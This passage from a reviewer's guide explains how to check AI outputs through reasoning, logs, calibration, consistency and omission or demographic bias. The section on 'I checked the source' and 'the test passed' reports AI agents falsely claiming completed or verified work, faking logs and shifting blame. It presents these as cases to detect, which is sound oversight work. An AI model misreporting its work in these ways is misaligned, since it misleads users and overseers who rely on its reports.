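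The exact rates depend on who or what does the judging. In earlier work on the same 10,276 answers, Young found that three ways of classifying them gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planted hints in multiple-choice questions are also unlike most real work. The experiments show that the reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

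### When displayed reasoning helps

Displayed reasoning can still help a reviewer find an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, describes tests in which a second model looked for particular behaviors, including misbehavior. The second model did substantially better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and final answers.

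Reading the reasoning alone wasn't always enough. In tests where the model's tools were broken or its task was impossible, the reasoning sometimes included a plan to disclose the problem, but the final answer presented unverified work as complete. A reviewer with access to both should compare them, looking especially for doubts in the reasoning that the answer omits.

A model's reasoning is most useful to a reviewer when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to reflect what produced the answer when the model needs it to perform well. In a long calculation, for example, a reviewer can see the error at once if the output shows 40/100 where the source has 40/120. On an easy question, the model may reach an answer early and then write reasons for it.

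Reasoning is also easier to check when the reviewer can test each step against something outside the text. The best case is reasoning written as a program that computes the answer, because the reviewer can run it. Judgments such as "this study seems more reliable" are much harder to test. An error in a displayed step is a good reason to investigate, but a chain of thought with no visible errors is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

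### "I checked the source" and "the test passed"

AI outputs often describe checks that the system supposedly ran. The evidence for such a claim is a log, a file or a rerun. Until the reviewer has seen one of these, the verdict on the claim is "not checked".

False reports of this kind are common in software work. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of them. They could not settle some claims from the records, so the true share may be higher. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and the share may differ for private company projects.

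Often the agent had run a real check that did not support its claim. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent passed 225 tests, sent its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". In another, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version. A reviewer who asked only whether the checks had passed would have accepted both reports.

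In other cases, a model reports that a check succeeded when it had failed or never happened. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft at OpenAI to say that an equation had been computed and verified, but the script had been given the expected answer, and the calculation it was supposed to perform had never produced that result. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a model that built a web-research agent and reported that all its citations resolved, one round after a judge had found no matching citations.

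The reviewer should get the log from the system that ran the check, because an agent can invent a log too. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) classifies 53 incidents as fabrication, a category that includes fake terminal logs. In one incident, an agent broke a program and then invented a history of changes that shifted the blame.

| Statement in the output | Evidence to ask for | What can still be wrong |
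|---|---|---|
| "I checked the source" | The exact passage and where it appears | The passage doesn't support the claim |
| "The test passed" | The full test record, with the version and conditions | The test covered another version or only part of the task |
| "I verified the calculation" | The inputs and the script, for the reviewer to rerun | The script already contains the expected answer |
| "I searched and found nothing" | The search terms, places searched and results | The search would have missed it |

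A summary can't replace these records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with logs from thousands of coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving out routine steps is reasonable, but the messages also resembled the original plan more closely as the work departed from it. Reviewers should therefore be especially careful with the summary when an agent changed course.

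Software can check a report against its log, with varying accuracy. Yang and colleagues' detector caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and human annotators had also marked 91% of the claims it flagged. With a plain request, the same model caught 60%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with a model judge, which accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person had found unsupported by the log. They drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

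Newer models seem to make fewer false reports. OpenAI (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the later GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports. Admissions of failure may be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

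A reviewer can often correct an overstated report without discarding the work behind it. One agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of the program it was meant for, and reported that the plugin should start normally. The plugin froze when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead have reported that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds in the simulation, and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

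## Checking whether stated confidence is justified

An output can describe a finding correctly and still express too much confidence in it. Reviewers have two checks for this. A hedge comparison compares the output's wording with the source's, so it works on a single claim. A calibration check compares stated confidence with accuracy, so it needs many claims that someone has already judged right or wrong.

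### Comparing hedges with the source

The reviewer lists every hedge, interval and limitation in the part of the source that the output relies on, then looks for each one in the output. Of the four items below, the exercise output keeps only the size of the trial:

| Trial report | AI output | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The programme "may" help | It "cut falls by 25%" | A firm statement replaced the hedge |
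| An interval from -3.1 to 19.8 percentage points | No interval | Lost |
| No measurement of balance | "It works by improving balance" | A firm statement replaced the limitation |
| 240 participants | "240 older adults" | Kept |

The change from "may" to "cut" in C2 matters most, because a hospital could act on it. Restoring "may" would fix the tone, but readers still wouldn't know how uncertain the result is. The corrected claim also needs the interval, or a statement that the trial could not rule out a small increase in the number of people who fall.

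A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't replace a hedge the output has dropped, because the warning applies equally to C1, which is right, and to C2, which goes too far. Outputs can also add doubt that the source doesn't have. If an output says that the trial "may have included" 240 people, the reviewer should delete the hedge, since readers stop noticing "may" when it appears everywhere.

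Lost hedges are probably common. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models favor helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and use few hedges. It also cites Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. An answer about a frightening diagnosis may therefore need to be checked for lost hedges more than most answers do.

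Hedging also varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found moderate or strong expressions of certainty in 96% of GPT-4o's English answers, while most expressions of confidence in its Japanese answers were hedges. When the source and the output are in different languages, it helps to ask someone who knows both whether a missing hedge changes the meaning.

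Comparing hedges can't show that a source overstates its own findings, and it can't be done for a claim with no source. In those cases, reviewers need a record of how often similar claims have turned out to be right.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Suppose an AI tool attaches a percentage to each of 100 claims, and a reviewer has checked them all:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap |
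|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

ECE = 60/100 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 40/100 × |0.70 − 0.65| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

The Brier score works claim by claim. It counts a right claim as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence:

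Brier = [48 × (0.95 − 1)² + 12 × (0.95 − 0)² + 26 × (0.70 − 1)² + 14 × (0.70 − 0)²] / 100
= (0.12 + 10.83 + 2.34 + 6.86) / 100 = 0.20

Zero is the best possible result on both measures. Over half of this Brier score comes from the 12 wrong claims made with 95% confidence, because squaring gives confident mistakes much more weight.

The ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. It also doesn't show whether the percentages help anyone find the wrong claims. In this example, 74 of the 100 claims are right. A tool that gave every claim 74% would have an ECE of zero, but its percentages would be useless for choosing which claims to check.

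Grouping can change the ECE too. Suppose 34 (85%) of the 40 claims at 70% confidence had been right. The tool would then be 15 points underconfident in that group and 15 points overconfident in the other, for an ECE of 0.15. If the reviewer put all 100 claims in one group, the average confidence would be 85% and the accuracy 82%, so the ECE would be only 0.03. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the Brier score, partly because it needs no groups.

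The Brier score does not show why a result is poor. If the tool had stated confidence levels of 80% and 65%, they would have matched its accuracy exactly, but its Brier score would have improved only from 0.20 to 0.19. Most of the score arises because the tool could not tell right claims from wrong ones within each group, which may mean only that the questions were hard. It is best to report the table of groups along with either number.

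A hundred claims is also a small sample. The 95% interval for 48 right out of 60 runs from about 68% to 88%, so the tool is clearly overconfident when it states 95%. For 26 out of 40, the interval runs from about 50% to 78%, which includes the stated 70%, so that gap could be chance. Both intervals assume that errors are independent, and they would be too narrow if several wrong claims came from the same bad source.

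### When the output gives words

Most outputs express confidence in words. Before judging the claims, a reviewer can sort them by wording, for example into those with no hedge, those with "probably" or "likely", and those with "may" or "might". If the hedges are informative, accuracy should fall from each group to the next. Suppose the 60 claims above had no hedge and the 40 contained "probably". The accuracies of 80% and 65% would suggest that "probably" marks less reliable claims. A team that had decided in advance to expect 95% accuracy from unhedged claims could also conclude that the tool is overconfident.

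Reviewers can calculate an ECE or a Brier score by converting confidence words to numbers, but the score then depends on the conversion. Reading "probably" as 70% will give a different score from reading it as 80%. Reviewers should therefore set the conversion before looking at the verdicts.

A confidence percentage that the model gives when asked afterwards is new output, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that it may partly reflect the wording of the request. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2023 study in which models gave their explanations an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad the explanations were.

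### How well calibrated the models of 2026 are

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, with three runs per question. Each answer came with a confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held irrelevant ones. The table shows the answers that two of the models gave with a confidence of 90 or more:

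| Model and folder | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was about 16 points too high in both conditions. It stated at least 90 for every answer in the smaller folder, so its confidence scores did little to separate good answers from bad ones. Fable 5 was close to calibrated at 90 and above, but not below. When it stated 80 to 89, it was right about 65% of the time, although that figure comes from just 46 answers.

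Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder had a stated confidence of 80 or more. Sánchez later found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of their formatting, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring lowered the share to about 50%. The table uses the original scoring, so it probably overstates the models' overconfidence somewhat.

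Some models do better on other tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some were about facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), compared with 0.1875 for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Five models did worse than random guessing at that confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367.

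They conclude that accuracy and calibration diverge, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That example is weak, since the two leading models' scores are the same to three decimal places. The one human volunteer's results are better evidence. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, compared with Gemini's 82.7%, but had almost the same Brier score (0.105).

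Calibration also depends on the task. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13. At GPT-5.2's highest confidence level, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gap was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, on Sánchez's financial questions. A team should therefore measure calibration on its own tasks and measure it again when the model changes.

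### Asking the same question several times

Asking a model the same question several times can help show whether it is guessing, without relying on its stated confidence. A model that lacks a fact has many plausible answers available, so it may give a different one each time. OpenAI describes three attempts to get Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday from DeepSeek-V3, which was told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would have seen a precise date, with nothing to suggest it was a guess.

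To use this method, a reviewer asks the question in several new conversations, so that the model can't see its earlier answers, and compares the facts in the answers rather than the wording. Disagreement about a claim is a reason to check it first, but doesn't prove the original answer wrong, since it may be the correct one.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the correct answer is 1. Models process text in chunks called tokens instead of letters, and starting a new conversation doesn't change that. A falsehood common in the training text, or a search tool that keeps returning the same bad page, can also produce consistent errors. In the exercise output, a model might give "improving balance" in every answer because that explanation is familiar.

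Switching to other companies' models only partly helps. Sánchez looked at the questions that at least one of the six models got wrong in the full folder. At least four models got the same question wrong in 47% of these cases, or 14% after rescoring. The size of the overlap is uncertain, but the models' errors were positively correlated both before and after rescoring.

For long texts, Bouchard and colleagues compared several versions of this method. They generated an original answer and ten more from the same prompt, then split the original into claims. The simplest version scores each claim by its average level of support across the other ten answers. More elaborate versions link all the claims and answers in a network, or turn each claim into a question and ask it repeatedly.

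They measured how often a correct claim scored higher than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The best version for each model and dataset reached 67% to 80%. The simple version was always within one percentage point of the best, and going beyond five extra answers brought almost no improvement.

Turning claims into questions worked poorly, partly because many such questions have several right answers. For example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might become "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer.

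The scores were useful for ranking claims but poor as probabilities, with calibration errors rarely below 0.1. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this would discard about 23 wrong ones and 27 right ones, so a reviewer would do better to check the low-scoring half first than to delete it. All the models in the comparison date from 2024 or 2025.

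### Why models guess, and attempts to stop it

OpenAI's argument that tests reward guessing rests on the average score of a guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or declining earns none, a model with probability p of being right averages p points by guessing, so guessing beats declining even when p is 1%. If each wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess averages p − L(1 − p) points, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Guessing then beats declining only above 50% confidence with a one-point penalty, and only above 75% with a three-point penalty.

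The first stage of training, as well as tests, leads models to guess at facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In OpenAI's example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects whether reducing guesses appears worthwhile. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was deducted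 for each wrong answer.

They then stated the scoring in each question. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. A user who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" can therefore expect the instruction to help somewhat, but not to ensure 90% accuracy.

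Other researchers have tried changing the prompt or the training. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, ask the model for its confidence and tell it the rewards for answering and for declining. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes a training method that rewards calibrated confidence as well as correct answers. The method cut calibration error by up to 90% while maintaining or improving accuracy, including on tasks the model was not trained on. The 90% figure is the best case, so typical reductions may be smaller.

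*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) argues that penalties for errors only raise the confidence a model needs before guessing improves its expected score. With a three-point penalty, a model gets the same point for a correct answer whether it was 76% or 99% confident. Penalties can therefore discourage low-confidence guesses without training the model to report its confidence.

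Some public rankings now penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored barely above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though the current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy.

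A high score doesn't rule out frequent guessing. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so its score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it didn't get right. That share was only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A low share doesn't show that a model has broad knowledge, though, since the small model LFM3-1.7B had the third lowest, at 8%.

Published rates can also change quickly. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said the fixes gave its best estimate of the available model's performance. Reviewers who cite such a rate should record the date they read it.

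### How readers respond to confident wording

Readers tend to overestimate how often a model is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read models' answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They rated a right answer above a wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

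The researchers then varied the wording and length. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in an answer, and longer explanations raised it. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which they did 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with a single sentence giving only the answer and the model's confidence. The models are old, but the result is still a good reason for reviewers to judge a claim separately from its explanation.

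Matching the wording to the model's internal probability made people's estimates more accurate but did not improve their own answers to the questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar finding for displayed confidence scores and explains that users can't tell which answers with the same score are wrong. A reviewer who knows that claims marked 80% are right 80% of the time still has to check the evidence to find the 20% that are wrong.

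More detailed confidence displays can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Participants saw either no confidence information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or colored highlights on uncertain words.

The highlights made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, perhaps because they felt the steps had already been checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The questions were hard for people without medical training, so an expert reviewer might benefit more but would still need to open the source.

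## Finding bias in what an output omits and whom it treats differently

An output can pass every check on its claims and still mislead, because those checks start from what the output contains. Suppose the AI had written only this about the exercise trial:

> In a trial of 240 adults over 65, 25% of those in an exercise programme fell within 12 months, compared with 33% of the others [1]. The programme may help prevent falls [1].

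Both sentences are faithful to the source, and the second keeps its hedge. But they leave out that nine people were injured while exercising, and a reviewer who checked only these two sentences wouldn't notice the omission.

Omissions may be more common than hallucinations in AI summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries of patient charts. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that this study found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. They also cite a study with a much smaller gap, in which 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

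### Listing the source's findings first

The first check is to read the source before the output and list its main findings. A reviewer who starts with a fluent summary may accept its choice of what matters. For a study, the list should cover the result, its uncertainty, any harms, what the researchers didn't measure and what they concluded. Here is such a list for the exercise trial, compared with the AI's original four-sentence output:

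| Finding in the trial report | In the output? | Whom the omission favors |
|---|---|---|
| The interval includes no benefit | No | The programme |
| Nine people suffered injuries while exercising | No | The programme |
| The researchers did not measure balance | No | The programme |
| The researchers conclude that the programme "may" help | No | The programme |

The last column helps to distinguish bias from brevity. Every omission here favors the programme, which suggests bias. If some had favored it and others had counted against it, the output would be incomplete but not slanted.

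Summaries have to leave things out, so the reviewer should record only omissions that could change what a reader believes or does. The omitted injuries qualify because they could affect whether hospitals follow the output's recommendation to adopt the programme. The five verdicts apply only to claims, so omissions belong in a separate list.

People and models can disagree about what is important enough to include. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models grading the importance of the same medical details had an agreement score (kappa) of only 0.18. Another pair of models, using a written grading guide, reached 0.66 on a different set of details. A team should therefore agree on what counts as a main finding before anyone reads the output.

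Fox and colleagues also tested whether AI judges detect omissions. They took accurate clinical notes and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Across eight judge designs, the judges ranked the flawed copy below the original 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. Telling yes-or-no judges to look for missing information didn't help much. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

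Listing the facts first worked better. One system extracted the facts from the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. It flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete notes. Both methods still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

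The benefit of a list to human reviewers is less certain. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught a quarter to a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages, about the same share as for factual errors. So unlike the judges, people don't seem to have particular trouble with omissions, but they miss enough of them that a list is probably worth the time.

Software can also suggest what is missing. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's notes clinicians would include in a summary. For each of 25 AI summaries, two clinicians reviewed the tool's top ten suggested omissions. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 for a system that had GPT-5-mini rate importance. The tool learns from what clinicians wrote in the past, so it could miss whatever they habitually left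 out.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI tools most often omitted patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms from notes of medical consultations. This suggests that reviewers of such notes could check for these omissions first.

### Searching for contrary evidence

Listing the findings of the cited sources won't reveal evidence that those sources leave out. If they all favour the same conclusion, a complete summary of them will too, so the second check is to write down the opposite conclusion and search for support for it. For the exercise output, the reviewer would look for trials in which similar programmes had no effect or caused injuries. A systematic review is a good place to start because it gathers all the studies on a question and should include those with disappointing results.

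The reviewer also tabulates the cited sources by position, origin and date. Suppose a longer answer about the exercise programme cited five sources:

| Source | Position | Origin | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial report | The programme "may" help | The hospital that ran the trial | 2023 |
| Press release | For | The same hospital | 2023 |
| News article | For | Repeats the press release | 2023 |
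| Blog post | For | A company that sells exercise programmes | 2021 |
| Guideline | For exercise in general | A national health agency | 2018 |

Three of the five sources rely on the same trial and a fourth has a commercial interest, so the answer has less independent support than it appears to. The guideline is older than the trial and doesn't cover this programme. The table can't show whether contrary evidence exists, so the reviewer also needs the search.

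AI search tools often give only one side of a debate. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked several of these tools 168 debate questions, including "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A model labeled the statements in each answer as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side. Ordinary AI search engines gave one-sided answers to roughly 50% to 83% of the questions. For research tools, the share ranged from 55% (GPT-5) to 95% (Copilot).

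Answers that cited more sources weren't always more balanced. Gemini's research tool was one-sided 80% of the time, even though it listed about 33 sources per answer, compared with about 18 for GPT-5's. These tests date from August 2025, so current tools may do better or worse.

A one-sided answer isn't always a fault, because someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels has asked for the reasons against it. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show that when GPT-5's research tool was asked opposite versions of the same debate question, it supported the side each version implied. At least one of those answers must misrepresent the overall evidence. A reviewer can check for this by asking the question with the opposite slant in a new conversation. If the conclusion reverses, the wording of the question probably decided it.

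### Whose work gets cited

The table of sources can also include authors, because AI-assisted reference lists seem to favor people who are already well known. In their audit of invented references, Zhao and colleagues linked the author names in arXiv papers' references to real researchers' profiles. Real researchers named in invented references had, on average, 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common in the invented references, a result the team calls suggestive.

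The linking method may have exaggerated the difference in prominence because it accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's own work. Someone with many publications has more chances to meet that condition.

Removing the invented references wouldn't necessarily remove the skew, because the real references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent authors more than those in similar papers did. AI recommendations could explain this, but the papers also tended to come from researchers who had published less, and newcomers may cite famous researchers anyway. Either way, a reviewer looking for contrary evidence should search beyond the best-known names.

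### When the evidence is lopsided

People disagree about what makes an answer balanced. *DeepTRACE* requires statements on both sides. This makes sense for questions that depend on values, such as whether a country should have compulsory military service, but it works badly when the evidence points strongly one way. An answer that included statements for and against a link between vaccines and autism would pass, while an accurate answer that gave only the evidence against one would fail. The requirement is also easy to meet, since an answer with twenty statements for a position and one against it counts as balanced.

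The main alternative is to give each position weight in proportion to its evidence. But somebody has to judge the proportions, and reviewers may mistake the view they hold, or the one they see most often, for the best-supported one. Counting sources doesn't solve this, as the five sources in the table show. A recent systematic review or an expert body's assessment is a better guide, although the reviewer should check for strong studies published since.

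For most outputs, it makes sense to treat facts and values separately. On questions of fact, the output should give the best-supported position, mention any serious minority view and explain how strong the evidence for that view is. On questions of value, it should set out the main positions without presenting any of them as fact.

Sometimes the evidence is too thin to support either side. An answer with one paragraph for the exercise programme and one against it would suggest that two bodies of evidence conflict, when the reviewer has found only one inconclusive trial.

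### Changing one detail

In the third check, the reviewer looks for unequal treatment by changing only a name, sex, nationality or political party in the input. The reviewer then runs both versions in separate conversations and compares the outputs.

In Rickman's study, Gemma summarized care records with the patient's gender swapped. In one summary, which contained nothing false, a woman went to the hospital after a fall and had "subsequent health complications". The summary of the same record with a man as the patient listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19.

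The pattern held across many records. Gemma used "complex" 167 times in the men's summaries and 105 times in the women's, often to describe a medical history. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. To check whether the models had invented diagnoses for the men, Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented cases, so the difference came mainly from omissions about women. Gemma and Llama 3 were small models released in 2024, and the result may not apply to their successors.

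Changing only one detail takes care. "Her" can become "him" or "his", and a simple find-and-replace may also change the sex of other people in the text. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) leaves quotations unchanged, as well as fixed phrases such as "White House" that a race swap would otherwise alter. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also swaps shorthand such as "28F", meaning a 28-year-old woman, and tells its editing model to keep all other medical content exactly as written. Names can signal race as well as sex, so in *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) drew each replacement name from the same racial group.

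For a party swap, the reviewer would change the politician's party but leave the proposals alone. For a nationality swap, the reviewer would check that details such as visa status still make sense. Raters should not know which version they are reading, so names and pronouns may need to be covered.

### Testing the difference

Suppose an AI summarizes 200 care records, each in a man's version and a woman's version, and a reviewer marks whether each summary describes the need for care as serious. In 168 pairs, both summaries get the same mark. In 24 pairs, only the man's summary describes the need as serious, and in 8 pairs, only the woman's does.

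McNemar's test asks whether the changes lean one way. It uses only the 32 pairs that differ, because the others don't favor either sex. If sex made no difference, the 32 pairs should split about evenly, with around 16 in each direction. The statistic is:

(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.005, meaning that if sex made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about five times in a thousand. An exact version of the test, which is more reliable when few pairs differ, gives 0.007.

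The men's summaries describe a serious need in 16 more records out of 200, a difference of 8 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13. The p-value doesn't show the size of this difference. Reviewers who test many details or words should expect some low p-values by chance. Rickman adjusted for this when comparing thousands of words.

The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If the 32 pairs had split 16 to 16, the statistic would be zero. The tool would be just as inconsistent but would not favor either sex.

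### Why one pair proves little

A model may change its answer after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence, trying to keep its meaning, it changed 14.1%. A different answer in one swapped pair is therefore weak evidence that gender caused the change. By this standard, the 32 changes in 200 pairs (16%) in the invented example would be unremarkable, so the case for bias rests on the 24-to-8 split.

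One recommended check compares each swap, such as male to female, with a rewording that changes a similar share of the text. On an earlier medical benchmark, only 5 of 120 tests were significant under this check, and none of those 5 involved gender. A rewording can slightly alter the meaning, which would make real bias harder to detect. But the method did find bias in short biographies, where swapping male to female lowered a model's odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" by about 40%, although this rarely changed the final choice.

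Young and Matthews also found that a model can change its ratings less often than another but favor one sex more. They gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency department cases and asked how urgent each case was. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, and its changes put men at a disadvantage slightly more often than women. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in only 12.0% of pairs, but it underrated the woman's urgency 2.15 times as often as the man's.

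They then removed the name, age and sex, which should have made the two versions nearly identical. DeepSeek-V3.1 still changed its rating in 11.9% of pairs, but the changes now split evenly between the two directions. This suggests that ordinary inconsistency explained how often the rating changed, while the patient details explained the direction. This explanation is incomplete, because a version that kept the age but removed the name and sex still had a ratio of 1.25.

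These problems make some results hard to interpret. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of 16 studies (93.7%) found gender bias. Yang and colleagues argue that past swap tests have typically not compared the effect of a swap with that of harmless rewording, so the 93.7% figure may be too high.

Large tests can also detect differences too small to matter. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* analyzed 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's prognosis 0.043 points better on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.4 showed no effects of sex.

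One pair can still be enough reason to correct an output. BART, an older model, wrote in a woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the man's. Even one such sentence could affect how a care worker treats that woman, as Rickman points out, so the reviewer should fix the summary. Across all the summaries, "unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could be chance, so the reviewer needs more pairs before calling the model biased.

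### When equal treatment is wrong

Some outputs should differ between groups. Whether a traveler needs a visa depends on nationality, and some symptoms suggest different causes in men and women. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that 91% of the paired questions should get the same answer, which implies that about 9% should not. Before running a swap test, the reviewer should write down which pairs ought to get the same answer.

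Researchers often leave out the difficult cases. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases involving sex-specific conditions, such as prostate problems. Rickman removed records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. This makes the comparisons cleaner, but the results don't show how the models handle cases in which sex matters.

A model can also treat groups equally but badly. When Young and Matthews told Gemini-3-Flash to reason step by step, the changes in its urgency ratings after a patient's sex was swapped no longer favored either sex. But its agreement with the hospital's own ratings fell from 0.60 to 0.01 on a version of kappa, so it was rating both men and women badly. Reviewers who run a swap test therefore also need to check whether the answers are right.

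Reviewers sometimes need to compare outputs with real-world rates. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* had GPT-4 invent patients for each of 15 heart and circulatory conditions, then compared the proportions of men and women with US health data. Men were overrepresented in 14 of the 15 conditions. Some of these conditions are more common in one sex, so an even split would have been the wrong standard.

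Reviewers may also have to choose between standards of fairness. Young and Matthews cite Chouldechova's proof that, except in special cases, several common standards can't all hold when an outcome is more frequent in one group. DeepSeek-V3.1 met one standard and failed another. At each urgency level it assigned, men and women were admitted to hospital at similar rates, but in the paired cases it underrated women's urgency about twice as often as men's. A team should choose its standard before seeing the results, because otherwise it may choose one that the tool passes.

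## Finding leakage of outside information into an output or a test

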